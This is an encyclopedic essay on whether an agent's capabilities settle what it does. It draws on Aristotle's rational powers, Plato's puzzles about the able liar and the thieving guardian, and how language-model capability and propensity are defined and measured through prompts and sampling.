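# Whether a system's capabilities settle what it will actually do

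## What it would mean for capabilities to settle behaviour

Philosophers have long studied the relation between what an agent can do and what it will do, asking how knowledge, desire and choice combine to produce an action. The subject is more recent in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers test what a trained system can do and then have to judge how it will behave once people are using it.

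Suppose a doctor and a poisoner have the same medical knowledge, including which drug acts on the heart, what dose steadies it and what dose stops it. Given the same patient and the same bottle, the doctor measures out a dose to cure the patient, while the poisoner measures out a lethal one. An observer with a complete list of what each of them knows could not tell from it which one was the poisoner.

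The two share a *capability*, meaning something a system can do. "System" here covers people and animals as well as machines. The evidence for a capability is reliable success when someone or something directs the system at the task in a suitable way. The success has to be reliable because a single success may be luck. The condition about direction allows for capabilities that have never been used, since a doctor who has never poisoned anyone would still succeed if she set out to. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies the same idea to AI. On its account, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper puts "tried" in quotation marks because it does not assume that a model is an agent.

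A *propensity*, or tendency, is what a system is inclined to do when it is capable of several behaviours. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of an AI system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be able to find the most productive allocation and still produce worse ones because a bias about age or gender distorts its choices. A propensity is a pattern in behaviour, whatever its cause. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a work-in-progress post from 2024, says that propensity evaluations measure which behaviours a model prioritises, not its motives.

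The *occasion* is the circumstances, tools and materials that a capability needs. A doctor, for example, needs drugs to cure patients. The *deciding factor* is whatever determines which of the available behaviours occurs. In the opening case, the obvious candidate is what each person wants. A deciding factor operates on a single occasion, whereas a propensity only becomes visible over many. The deciding factor can also go against the propensity, as when a doctor with a long record of healing chooses to kill on one occasion.

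### Three claims about "can" and "will"

Discussions of capability often run together three claims:

- What a system cannot do, it will not do.
- What a system can do, it will do.
- A system's capabilities, a deciding factor and the occasion together fix what it does.

It seems true by logic alone that a system will not do what it cannot do, since whatever happens must have been possible. But luck complicates what counts as being able. Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* discusses Susie, a child who is bad at darts. Susie would be wrong to say that she is able to hit the bull's-eye on her next throw, even though she might hit it by accident. Because she might, her mother would also be wrong to tell her flatly that she is unable to. And it sounds contradictory to say that Susie is unable to hit the board but will hit it by luck. So "able" requires more than a bare possibility, while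 "unable" rules out even that, and neither word applies to Susie. Santorio's explanation is that "able" carries a presupposition: if the thing happens, some state of the person (such as an intention to throw) is enough to cause it in the right circumstances. If the thing cannot happen at all, the presupposition is trivially met, and "unable" keeps its plain meaning.

Capability, in the sense of reliable success, requires more than possibility. A person who lacks medical knowledge can still pick a fatal dose off the shelf by mistake, but will not do so repeatedly across different drugs. The inference from "cannot" to "will not" therefore holds strictly for what is impossible, but for a missing capability it holds only if one allows for flukes. It is still very useful with that allowance. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses this inference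 when it describes tests of dangerous capabilities as giving upper bounds on risk.

A system does not necessarily do whatever it can do. The doctor in the opening case can kill the patient but does not. Some capabilities also cannot all be exercised at once. Aristotle observed in *Metaphysics* that medicine can produce both disease and health, so a doctor who exercised every capability would have to make the same patient well and ill at the same time. He concluded that something else must decide, and named desire or will. The same applies to capabilities that are not opposites, since a pianist who knows a hundred pieces plays only one at a time.

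One can rescue the claim by saying that a person "can" do something only if she has the skill and the occasion and also wants to do it, with no stronger wish against it. The claim then cannot fail. Skill and occasion alone are not enough. Philosophers distinguish having a skill at all (a general ability) from being able to use it here and now (a specific ability), but the doctor with the bottle in her hand and the patient in front of her has the specific ability to kill, and she still doesn't. Everyday speech sometimes comes close to including the wish in "can", as when someone asks the doctor to poison a rival and she answers that she couldn't possibly.

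If capability includes the wish to use it, the doctor lacks a capability that the poisoner has, although they know the same things. Worse, an observer would have to find out what the doctor wants before deciding whether she has the capability, and knowing what she wants is already most of what is needed to predict what she will do. "What it can do, it will do" then becomes trivially true and useless for forecasting. It seems better to define capability without the wish and accept that the claim is false.

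The real dispute is over whether capabilities, a deciding factor and the occasion together determine what a system does. This claim is also empty if "deciding factor" just means whatever turned out to settle the matter, because every possible behaviour would confirm it. The claim has content only if an observer could, at least in principle, identify the deciding factor before the system acts.

Santorio's account of an expert dart player, Ava, is a small worked example of a version with content. It uses a causal model, a set of variables joined by equations that describe what depends on what. Four variables each take the value 1 (yes) or 0 (no): C, whether the circumstances are favourable; I, whether Ava intends to throw; M, whether she makes a correct throwing movement; and T, whether she hits the target. The equations are

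M = I

T = min(C, M)

so the dart hits only if the movement is correct and no gust of wind or shove spoils it. Given good circumstances, Ava's intention is sufficient for a hit. For Ben, a beginner, M depends partly on chance, and the same intention in the same circumstances guarantees nothing. Ava's skill appears in the model as the equation M = I, the dependable link from intention to movement. Her intention is the deciding factor, and C is the occasion.

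The model leaves out where the intention comes from, which people disagree about. On one view, Ava's desires and beliefs fix her intention as firmly as her intention fixes the throw. On another, a person with the same knowledge and desires, on the same occasion, could either act or hold back. Someone who takes the second view can still accept the claim by treating the choice itself as the deciding factor, but then nobody could have used the claim to predict the choice. A more practical difficulty is that agents usually want several things at once. We can know that the poisoner wants his victim dead and still not know what he will do, if he is also afraid of prison.

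### How a language model works

The same three claims apply to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, but understanding how they apply requires a rough knowledge of how developers build and run these models.

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next. During training, software repeatedly gives the model a passage from an enormous body of text, compares its scores with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the right token would score higher. Training on textbooks, crime novels and forum arguments favours parameters that capture much of what those texts contain, including knowledge with opposed uses. For example, a pharmacology manual usually gives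 the safe and dangerous doses of a drug on the same page.

A model at this stage continues almost any kind of text, and it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore *fine-tune* it, training it further on a smaller set of examples or ratings. The examples show how an assistant should answer. The ratings record which of several answers a person or another model preferred, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Developers also use fine-tuning to get a model to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses may still have the underlying knowledge. Harding and Sharadin point to "jailbreaks", specially written prompts that get models to answer requests they would normally refuse.

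In ordinary use, a model's parameters stay fixed, and whoever runs the model steers it through the text it receives. The company offering a chatbot typically places standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, before the conversation, often where the user cannot see them. A hospital might instruct a model to discuss dosages freely with staff, while a homework service might forbid the subject to a model with identical parameters. Researchers also use system prompts in experiments. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes changing a model's system prompt to move it along a scale of some tendency, from −3 to +3.

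The last step is *sampling*. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws the next token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A token's probability is proportional to e^(score/temperature). If the only possible tokens are "yes", with a score of 2, and "no", with a score of 1, the model produces "yes" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different draw near the beginning can change the rest of the answer. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently on two attempts, with no change in its parameters or instructions.

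### Luck, boundaries and chance in a language model

When a system samples its output at random, it is hard to say what it cannot do. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any given text, including a flawless medical diagnosis. If that chance were enough for a capability, UNIFORM could do everything a language model can. Researchers therefore require a capability to be reliable, but they differ considerably on how reliable it must be.

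*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sets a low threshold for capability. It counts a model as capable if a correct answer lies anywhere among the responses the model can generate, which in practice means a success rate between one in a thousand and one in a hundred per attempt. If the chance of success is p, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a success rate far enough above zero to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. It also reports that after 128 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A model with a true rate of 1% would fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time. A system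 that cannot do something will not do it, but testers can rarely establish more than that it has not done it so far. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand attempts will still occur about a thousand times in a million conversations.

The question of how much to count as part of a capability also arises when deciding where the model ends. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and treat the system prompt and sampling method as background conditions, though they regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention. CeSIA's chapter is mainly about AI *systems*, which include the system prompt and other surrounding parts. In the homework service that forbids talk of dosages, the model can state the lethal dose of a drug, but the system built around it perhaps cannot. The more influences on behaviour the boundary includes, the closer "can" comes to "will", as it did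 when the doctor's wishes were counted as part of her abilities. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol", so anyone claiming a capability must at least say what was inside the boundary and what was outside.

As for the joint claim, a model's parameters, its instructions, the question and the temperature together fix the probabilities of its possible outputs, and a random draw selects one. If the draw counts as part of the occasion, everything is fixed, but nobody forecasting the model's behaviour knows the draw in advance. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) shows how much this can matter with a hypothetical example in which a model attempts ten tasks four times each. In one version, it solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none, so anyone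 who knows which six can predict each result. In another, it solves nine tasks at least once each but no task all four times. The model can do more in that version, but a forecaster who knew exactly which tasks it could solve still could not predict the result of a given attempt at any of the nine.

Forecasters can therefore reasonably hope, at most, that a language model's capabilities and tendencies together give the likelihood of each behaviour in a given kind of situation. Early evidence favours this weaker claim. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues deliberately pushed the tendencies of six families of models in one direction or the other, and they predicted performance better from capabilities and tendencies combined than from either alone.

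## Aristotle on skills that can produce opposite results

Aristotle discusses what it is to be able to do something most fully in book Theta, the ninth book of his *Metaphysics*. He uses the word *dunamis*, which translators usually render as "power" or "capacity", for a fire's power to heat as well as a builder's power to build. A power in his main sense is a source of change in another thing, or in the same thing considered as other. A doctor who treats herself is an example of the second case, since she causes the change as a doctor and undergoes it as a patient.

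### The Megarians and the resting builder

The doctor in the opening case has a power to kill that she does not use. The Megarians, whom Aristotle criticises in chapter 3 of Theta, would have denied this. They held that a thing can do something only while it is doing it, so a man can build while he is laying bricks but not while he is eating lunch. (Later writers describe the Megarians as a school, though *The Megaric Possibility Paradox* notes that they may have been a looser group.) If the Megarians were right, agents could do only what they were already doing, and nothing would have to determine how they use their powers.

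Aristotle's first reply concerns crafts. To be a builder is to be able to build, so on the Megarian view a man stops being a builder whenever he puts down his tools. But people acquire a craft by learning it, and they lose it by forgetting, through some accident or with the passing of time. A builder who stops for lunch hasn't forgotten how to build, yet the Megarians must say that he loses his craft and then regains it, without relearning it, when he resumes work. Aristotle makes the same point about the senses, arguing that if people had sight only while they were seeing, they would go blind many times a day.

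Aristotle also argues that the Megarian view would make all movement and coming into being impossible. If something that is not happening cannot happen, then a man who is standing can never sit down.

The argument about change is probably the weaker of the two. It assumes that what "cannot" happen will never happen, and a Megarian could answer that the standing man cannot sit *now* but will be able to when he sits. The argument about the builder is harder to answer. Some lasting difference must explain why he lays a sound wall after lunch and a passer-by who never learned the craft does not, and that difference must have been there while both men were idle. Unlu, drawing on Martin Heidegger's interpretation, says the two sides disagree about when a capacity is present, with the Megarians holding that it is present when someone is enacting it and Aristotle that it is present when someone possesses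 it.

### Why one skill covers both health and disease

If people have powers that they are not using, we can ask how far those powers determine what they will do. In chapter 2, Aristotle sorts powers by where they reside. Some belong to lifeless things and others to living things. Those that belong to the reasoning part of the soul are rational powers, which include all the arts and productive kinds of knowledge, such as medicine and housebuilding. The rest are non-rational.

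A non-rational power has only one kind of effect. A hot thing can heat but not cool, whereas medicine can produce both health and disease. In this chapter, Aristotle explains the difference by appealing to knowledge rather than to the doctor's ability to choose. Knowledge, he says, is a *logos*, an account of what something is, and the same account explains both a thing and its "privation", meaning its absence from something that could have had it.

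*Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (Campbell, 2026) illustrates the explanation with a definition from an ancient commentary, in which health is the right measure of hot and wet elements in a living body. On this definition, disease is the lack of that measure in a living body. Anyone who has the account of health can therefore reach the account of disease by negating it, without a second body of knowledge. The restriction to living bodies matters because a stone also lacks the right measure but is not ill.

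Aristotle adds that the account applies to health in its own right but to disease only "accidentally", which here seems to mean indirectly, by negation. On Campbell's interpretation, this is because health is one condition while disease is many. A body can be too hot, too cold, too wet or too dry, and all these conditions have in common is that they fall short of the right balance. So health is "prior in account" to disease, meaning that the account of disease includes the account of health, but not the other way round.

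This priority lies in the definitions and does not mean that medical knowledge inclines its owner to heal. As Campbell points out, people may well have developed medicine in order to heal, but Aristotle's point does not depend on that. A poisoner's knowledge also starts from the account of health, without making him any kinder.

Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, finds a sense in which medicine aims only at healing. Aristotle holds that people deliberate about means, not ends. Healing is the doctor's end, so on Grgić's reading nobody can decide *as a doctor* not to heal. A doctor who prescribes a lethal drug does so as something else, perhaps as a man who wants revenge. Grgić acknowledges that the premise about ends is controversial. Even if it is true, an observer cannot tell from someone's medical knowledge whether she is about to act as a doctor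 or as someone seeking revenge.

### From the account to the act

Aristotle says that a doctor can produce either health or disease because she has a single account that covers both. Her soul contains a source of movement, and it can start either process by linking it to that account. Her skill cannot work the way fire does, which heats things by being hot itself. If it did, she would need one property that produces health and a contrary one that produces disease, and Aristotle holds that contraries do not occur together in the same thing.

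Aristotle describes the linking in more detail in an earlier book of the *Metaphysics*, in a passage that Grgić uses to explain rational powers. The doctor begins with what health is and works backwards. If this patient is to be healthy, his body must be in an even state; if it is to be in an even state, it must be warm; and so on, until she reaches something she can do herself. Her thinking ends there and production begins, following the same steps in reverse until the patient is healthy. A doctor who wanted to do harm could start from the same account of health and work backwards from a disturbed balance.

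The opposite result is less obvious for other crafts. Grgić argues that the opposite of building a house is building an unusable one, not demolishing one. A house is a shelter for people and property, and a builder who knows this can arrange the same bricks and timbers so that they fail to shelter anyone, for instance by making a roof that is likely to fall on the residents. Grgić answers the objection that anyone can build a bad house by saying that an untrained person succeeds or fails by luck, whereas a builder can produce the failure on purpose because he knows what makes a house a shelter. By the same reasoning, someone who picks a fatal dose off the shelf by mistake is not exercising medical knowledge.

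A craft also covers a fairly limited range of opposites. If a builder can make a house, a stall and a garage, and these have different accounts, Grgić counts three rational powers. Aristotle's theory therefore explains how one piece of knowledge can serve contrary purposes, but it does not explain in the same way how a person chooses among the many unrelated things she knows how to do.

### Desire or choice decides

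The claim that one power extends to contraries creates a puzzle about how it ever produces a result, and Aristotle takes this up in chapter 5. His full argument runs as follows:

1. When a thing with a non-rational power meets something that it can act on, in suitable conditions, it must act.
2. Each non-rational power has one kind of effect, but a rational power extends to contrary effects.
3. If a rational power also had to act whenever it met its object, it would produce contrary effects at the same time.
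4. That is impossible.
5. So a rational power does not have to act just because it has met its object, and something else must decide.
6. What decides is desire or choice.

*Introduction* (2026), which opens a journal issue on powers of this kind, illustrates the first step with fire and wax. When fire is next to wax and nothing is in the way, the wax gets hot.

Grgić rejects the option of avoiding the contradiction by defining medicine as a power to heal at one time and to harm at another. On that definition, Grgić argues, medicine would be two simpler powers joined together, but Aristotle's explanation in chapter 2 requires a single power.

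The first five steps strongly support the claim that medical knowledge does not settle what a doctor does. The sixth step, that desire or choice determines which of two opposite results the doctor produces, does not follow from them. Chance or some detail of the patient's condition could also determine the result. Aristotle's reasons for naming desire or choice come from elsewhere.

"Choice" here translates *prohairesis*, a desire that a person forms by deliberating about how to reach an end. An angry man's craving for revenge is a desire. If he works out that the best way to get revenge is to swap two bottles, and resolves to do it, he has made a choice. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle means to include both in chapter 5. Campbell thinks Aristotle means choice, since using medical knowledge normally involves working out the means. Grgić allows that a passing desire can also be decisive.

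*On the Soul* supplies some of the missing support. In lines from book 3, chapter 9 that Campbell quotes, Aristotle observes that a person with medical knowledge may not be healing anyone, and infers that something other than the knowledge controls whether he acts on it. He also argues that the contemplative part of the mind cannot start movement, because a moving creature is always pursuing or avoiding something, and contemplation does not concern what to do, pursue or avoid. In the next chapter he concludes that desire is the power that starts movement.

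The argument about contraries shows only that something must select between healing and harming. The idle doctor in *On the Soul* (*De Anima*) does neither, which shows that knowledge may not lead to any action at all. In the same chapter, Aristotle notes that self-controlled people have appetites and do not act on them, so we can't tell what a person will do just from knowing that they have a desire.

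### Why the agent must then act

After claiming in chapter 5 of Theta that desire decides, Aristotle concludes that someone with a rational power *must* do what it enables her to do whenever she decisively desires to do it and is in the circumstances in which she has the power. On this view, a doctor who has the knowledge, the patient and the medicine, and who decisively desires to heal, cannot still hold back. This is a strict version of the claim that capabilities, a deciding factor and the occasion together fix what an agent does.

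Aristotle decides that he does not need to add "if nothing external prevents it," because a power is always a power to act under certain conditions, and those conditions already exclude obstacles. A doctor whose hands someone has tied is not in the circumstances in which she has the power, so she is not a counterexample. He adds that people who want contrary things at the same time will not do both, because nobody has a power to do both at once.

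Shaikh (2019), in *Aristotle's Theory of Powers*, uses this necessity to distinguish powers from ordinary dispositions. An irritable man will usually snap at someone who annoys him, but he may have seen the error of his ways and restrain himself while remaining irritable, so irritability is only a tendency. On Shaikh's reading, a power necessarily produces its result when its triggering conditions are met. For a rational power, those conditions are the desire and the right circumstances.

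The claim that a person must do what she "decisively" desires is empty if the decisive desire is just whichever one she ends up acting on. Aristotle's account of deliberation gives the claim some content, because a choice starts from an end the person has and proceeds through her beliefs about how to reach it. An observer who knew the end and the beliefs could often work out the choice before the act. The observer could predict much less if the person had two strong appetites that pulled in different directions. In chapter 5, Aristotle offers no way to measure which appetite is stronger and says only that the person will not act on both.

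The necessity is also conditional. An agent who has the desire must act, but Chapter 5 leaves open whether she had to have that desire. This is one reason to be careful about reading a theory of free will into the chapter. Kim Frost argues that Aristotle's view of these powers has little to do with freedom and that he treats voluntary action as a different topic.

### What a doctor exercises when she uses medicine

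Philosophers still disagree about what counts as exercising a rational power such as medicine. A hot thing exercises its power by heating. Charlotte Witt, Stephen Makin, Jonathan Beere and Frost all hold that medicine is exercised in either of two contrary changes, making a patient healthy or making a patient ill. Campbell argues that it is exercised only in knowing, that is, in contemplating what health or disease is, and that any change in the patient comes later, with the help of a desire.

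Aristotle's Greek leaves open whether medicine relates to health by producing it or by knowing it. Readers in English may not notice the question, because in W. D. Ross's translation each rational power is "capable of contrary effects", which sounds like two changes. In Campbell's more literal version, the same powers are only "of contraries", and medical expertise is "of health and disease". Ross came close to Campbell's position in his 1924 commentary. He wrote that opposite results may follow from a single account, but that the account is never their only cause, because a desire to cure accompanies it in one case and a desire to kill in the other.

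Campbell's main argument concerns Aristotle's reason for saying that rational powers are of contraries, which is that one account reveals both a thing and its privation. This reason is about knowledge and its objects. Campbell shows that it is an instance of the general principle that the same knowledge covers both members of a pair of opposed or correlated things. Aristotle uses this principle in many places, some of which have nothing to do with making or doing. In book Gamma of the *Metaphysics*, he uses it to show that the science that studies sameness and equality must also study difference and inequality. This science is purely theoretical, so the principle cannot be about producing two results. In *Parts of Animals*, he uses it to raise the worry that if natural scientists studied reason, they would also have to study everything that reason can think about, which is everything.

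Another argument relies on a small difference in wording. Aristotle calls rational powers origins of *change*, but when he explains how a doctor produces health or disease, he separately mentions that the soul has an origin of *motion*. Campbell identifies this second origin with desire, which fits what Aristotle says in *On the Soul* about thought not starting movement. On this reading, two partial causes must act together. The account of health gives the doctor a starting point for working out what to do, and her desire sets her body moving.

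There is also good evidence that the contraries are changes produced in something else, and Campbell sets out much of it. Aristotle defines powers as sources of change in something else, and he counts the arts as powers because they fit that definition. A doctor who only contemplates disease changes nothing in anyone else. Aristotle's example of a non-rational power is the hot thing's power to heat, which is a power to bring about a change, and one would expect his parallel example of medicine to work the same way. In chapter 5 he says that non-rational powers are *productive* of one effect each while rational powers are of contraries, and it is natural to carry the word "productive" over to the second half of the sentence. Grgić also cites a remark in chapter 9 that the same power is for building and for demolishing, both of which are changes.

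Grgić thinks that something can be a source of change without setting anything in motion. In his view, a builder's craft and desire both cause the house to be built. Desire explains why the builder's body moves at all, and craft explains why the movements amount to building a house and why he lays the foundations before framing the roof. Shaikh makes a similar point with an architect, who causes a building to be the way it is without touching it.

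If this is right, it helps Campbell explain how mere knowledge can count as a source of change, but weakens his argument from the separate role of desire. Witt, Makin, Beere and Frost can agree that medicine never moves anyone by itself and still say that healing is what medicine does when a desire joins it. Fire does not heat wax by itself either, since someone has to bring the two together. Campbell's appeal to the general principle about knowledge is harder to answer, at least as an explanation of why medicine covers two things. His view is odd as a description of what doctors do with medicine, because it implies that a doctor who treats a patient and a doctor who only thinks about the treatment exercise their skill equally.

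Frost gives a different defense of the two-change reading, arguing that it makes both results "no accident" relative to the power. When a skilled poisoner kills, his medical knowledge explains the death as fully as a doctor's knowledge explains a recovery. Aristotle's remark that medicine concerns disease "accidentally" is consistent with this, because he means that disease is defined indirectly, while Frost means that the poisoner's success is no fluke. *Introduction* reports that Frost requires the knowledge to be systematic, with rich connections between health and such things as body temperature. A person who knows only that a certain berry kills would presumably lack the power.

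Both sides agree that medical knowledge leaves open whether the patient gets better or worse. They disagree about how much of the result to attribute to the skill, and so about what an observer learns from seeing that result. On the two-change reading, a cure is the activity of the skill itself. Campbell holds that a skill and a desire produce the cure together, and that the skill could have been just as active if the doctor had done nothing.

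### Acting or holding back

Helen Steward, one of the modern philosophers who explain agency through powers to act or not to act, reads chapter 5 differently. According to Campbell, she thinks the passage contrasts powers found in lifeless things with powers found only in living things, and that the second kind leave open whether the creature acts at all. She points out that in Ross's translation "the animal" does whichever thing it desires decisively. She also says that Aristotle allows choice to some non-human animals. If she is right, the chapter is about far more than arts such as medicine.

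Campbell's reply is persuasive and rests mostly on the surrounding lines. One clause before the disputed sentence, Aristotle introduces the two kinds of power as rational and non-rational, so these are the kinds he then contrasts. Immediately after the sentence, he draws his conclusion about everything that has a *rational* power. The word "animal" is not in the Greek, where the verb has no stated subject. Elsewhere, Aristotle restricts choice to adult human beings.

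Maria Alvarez finds the power to act or not act in another text, the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle says that when acting is "up to us", so is not acting. Campbell answers that the Greek phrase for "up to us" has no connection with *dunamis*, Aristotle's word for a power. He takes Aristotle to mean that we, and not nature, necessity or chance, cause both what we do and what we fail to do. A captain who could have steered his ship to safety, but did not, is the cause of the wreck. It does not follow that he has one special power that he exercises both when he steers and when he doesn't.

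Steward's broader claim in *Two kinds of two-way powers*, that Aristotle's texts contain more than one important distinction between kinds of power, may well survive this reply. Desire moves animals as well as people, and a dog that wants to lie down differs from a fire even though the dog has no craft. But the argument of chapter 5 does not apply to the dog, because it depends on a power that would produce opposite results if it acted automatically, and Aristotle derives such powers only from knowledge.

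### Having a power here and now

Grgić raises a doubt that affects both of the main readings. He distinguishes two ways of having a rational power. A trained builder has the power *simpliciter* simply by having learned the craft, and he keeps it even when he has no bricks. He has it *determinately* when he is in a position to build this house, from these materials, here and now. Only the determinate power is a power to act. Grgić claims that this power is not two-sided, even though the power that comes from learning is.

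Grgić argues that the determinate power already includes a desire. Suppose a builder wants to make money and concludes that the best way is to build a house. He then forms a desire to build and starts working out how. When he judges that he should lay the foundations first, and the materials are there, he has the determinate power. By then he has already settled whether to build a good house or a bad one. For Grgić, desire is decisive in that it moves the builder's body to carry out the option his reasoning has already selected. Ross had instead held that desire or choice decides between the options.

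Grgić supports this with the end of chapter 5, where Aristotle says that a person who wants to do contrary things at once will not do them, because he does not have the power to do them in that way. Grgić infers that someone with conflicting desires has no determinate power and is not capable of acting.

The wording of the chapter gives some reason to doubt this. Aristotle includes the object's presence and state among the conditions for having the power. He mentions desire separately, as something that must be added to the power before the agent has to act. On the more natural reading, a doctor standing over her patient with the bottle in her hand, but still undecided, is already able to heal him and able to poison him, which is also how the opening section described her specific ability. Grgić has to say that she is not yet able to do either.

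His version would bring Aristotle close to the Megarians. If the power to act here and now includes the desire, the materials and the absence of obstacles, then anyone who has it must act, and nobody has it while idle. Aristotle would still hold, against the Megarians, that a builder at lunch keeps the power he learned. But the determinate power would not help predict what the builder will do, for the same reason that a capability that includes the wish to use it would not.

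## Plato's able liar and Aristotle's distinction between skill and character

Aristotle's teacher, Plato, had already built two puzzles about honesty and justice on the fact that one skill can serve opposite purposes. In one, the truthful person and the liar turn out to be the same person, and in the other, the just person turns out to be a kind of thief. Aristotle answers that honesty and justice are not skills, which gives an observer something besides skill to use in predicting what a person will do.

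### The best liar about arithmetic

In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926), Socrates questions Hippias, a travelling teacher who charges for his lessons. Hippias claims to have mastered many arts, and once went to Olympia wearing only things he had made himself, including his ring and sandals. He has been lecturing on Homer, and he says that Achilles is truthful and Odysseus false, and that truthful and false men are complete opposites.

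Socrates first gets Hippias to agree that false men have a power. They deceive knowingly and through intelligence, so someone too ignorant to tell a falsehood would not be false. Socrates says a person has power if he does what he wishes when he wishes, leaving aside illness and the like. This power is close to capability, since the wish directs it but is not part of it.

Socrates imagines someone asking Hippias to multiply three by seven hundred. Hippias is good at calculation, so he could give the true answer more quickly than anyone else. He could also lie more reliably, since an ignorant man who wanted to lie might say 2,100 by accident. The person best able to tell the truth about numbers is therefore also best able to lie about them. Socrates finds the same in geometry and astronomy, and challenges Hippias to name a field where the truthful man and the false man are different people.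 Hippias can't think of one, and Socrates concludes that Achilles and Odysseus are alike.

Plato's arithmetic example is weaker than it looks, because the problem has only one right answer. Someone who can't multiply could answer "five" with little risk of telling the truth by accident. Knowledge matters much more when the lie has to be believable, as when a poisoner needs a dose that will pass for treatment.

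A bigger problem is that Socrates has shown at most that anyone who lies reliably about numbers must know arithmetic. To conclude that the truthful man and the liar are the same person, he needs the converse, that anyone who knows enough to lie is a liar. Hippias concedes this early on, when he accepts Socrates' summary that the false are "those who are wise and powerful in uttering falsehoods".

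Hippias later objects that Achilles says false things without meaning to. Achilles announced that he would sail home and then stayed because the army was in trouble, whereas Odysseus lies by design. Socrates replies that this makes Odysseus the better man. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't go any faster, and a doctor who harms patients on purpose knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake. After many more cases of this kind, he turns to justice:

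1. Justice is a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both.
2. So the more powerful and wiser soul is the more just.
3. That soul is also better able to do both good and shameful acts, and when it does shameful ones, it does them voluntarily.
4. A good man is a man with a good soul.
5. So the man who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man.

Hippias says that he cannot agree, and Socrates says that he cannot agree with himself either.

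The words "if there be such a man" allow that no such man exists. In other dialogues, such as the *Protagoras*, Plato has Socrates argue that nobody does wrong willingly. If that is right, anyone who really knows what is good will want it, and the fifth step describes nobody. Justice could then be a kind of knowledge without leading to injustice, because anyone who had this knowledge would also have the right desire.

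### The guardian who can steal

Plato reaches a similar result in the first book of the *Republic* (published by Perseids with notes by the scholar Paul Shorey). Polemarchus defends a saying of the poet Simonides, which he takes to mean that justice is helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates treats justice in this sense as a skill and asks what it is for. A doctor is best able to help friends and harm enemies in matters of health, and a ship's pilot is best able to do so at sea. Polemarchus suggests that in peacetime the just man is the best partner in money matters. Socrates objects that anyone buying a horse would rather have a partner who knows horses, which leaves the just man useful only for keeping money safe while nobody is using it.

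Socrates then observes that people who are good at preventing something are also good at doing it. The boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, and the person who knows best how to guard against a disease is also best at spreading it undetected. So if the just man is good at guarding money, he is also good at stealing it. Polemarchus protests that he no longer knows what he meant.

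Socrates is right about knowledge. A treasurer who knows every lock and every gap in the accounts is equally well placed to protect the money or to take it. But people want a just treasurer because she won't take it, and no amount of knowledge guarantees that.

In a note to the Perseids text, Shorey says that Plato commits the fallacy intentionally, as he does in the *Hippias Minor*, and that Aristotle was responding to it when he distinguished a *hexis* (a state of character) from a *dunamis* (a power). This seems plausible, because Socrates rejects the conclusion of the *Hippias Minor*. Both arguments assume that justice is a skill, and their absurd results are a good reason to doubt that assumption.

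### What makes someone a liar

Aristotle replies to the *Hippias Minor* by name in book Delta of the *Metaphysics*, a kind of dictionary of philosophical terms. He says the argument rests on the mistaken assumption that the false man is the one who *can* deceive. On his own definition, a false man is good at getting people to accept false accounts and is also "fond of" such accounts for their own sake. The Greek word translated as "fond of" is related to *prohairesis*, or choice.

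A swindler who lies only for money is not false under this narrow definition. The difference matters for prediction because a man who likes lying for its own sake will also lie when he has nothing to gain.

Aristotle also criticises the comparison with bodily skills, using one of Socrates' own examples, the man who limps on purpose. This man is better off than a lame man because he is only imitating a limp and his legs are sound. If he had willingly made himself lame, he would presumably be worse, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of moral character. A person who cheats a neighbour on purpose is acting unjustly, not imitating injustice, since the neighbour has lost the money.

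Socrates' cases also depend on what "better" means. In another entry in the same book, Aristotle notes that people speak of "a good thief", applying a word for excellence to something bad. A good thief has everything that thieving requires. Similarly, a doctor who harms patients on purpose may be better at medicine than an incompetent one without being a better person.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, available in English in the Perseus online collection, applies the distinction to argument. Aristotle says that a speaker should be able to argue for opposite conclusions in order to see how matters really stand and to answer people who argue unfairly, but that nobody should persuade others to do wrong. He admits that a skilled speaker can do great harm, but says the same is true of strength, health, wealth, generalship and every other good thing except virtue.

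He then compares the sophist, who deliberately uses fallacious arguments, with the dialectician, who is skilled at reasoning from widely accepted opinions. Aristotle says that what makes a sophist is "not the faculty but the moral purpose". The dialectician could produce the same fallacies. In public speaking, however, people call both honest and dishonest speakers "rhetoricians", so knowing that a man is a rhetorician doesn't help them decide whether to trust him. According to Hill, in *The Amorality of Aristotle's Rhetoric*, most commentators have described the treatise as morally neutral, while a minority find a moral commitment in part or all of it. Aristotle could be neutral about the skill if he thought that a speaker's purpose determined how he would use it.

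### Why character leads only one way

At the start of book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives a reason for the claim that nobody can misuse virtue, though people can misuse almost anything else. He describes justice as a state of character that makes people disposed to do what is just, act justly and wish for what is just. The same science or power covers both of two contraries, he says, but a state of character that has a contrary does not produce the contrary's results. Health, for example, leads people to do only what is healthy, and a man walks healthily when he walks as a healthy man would.

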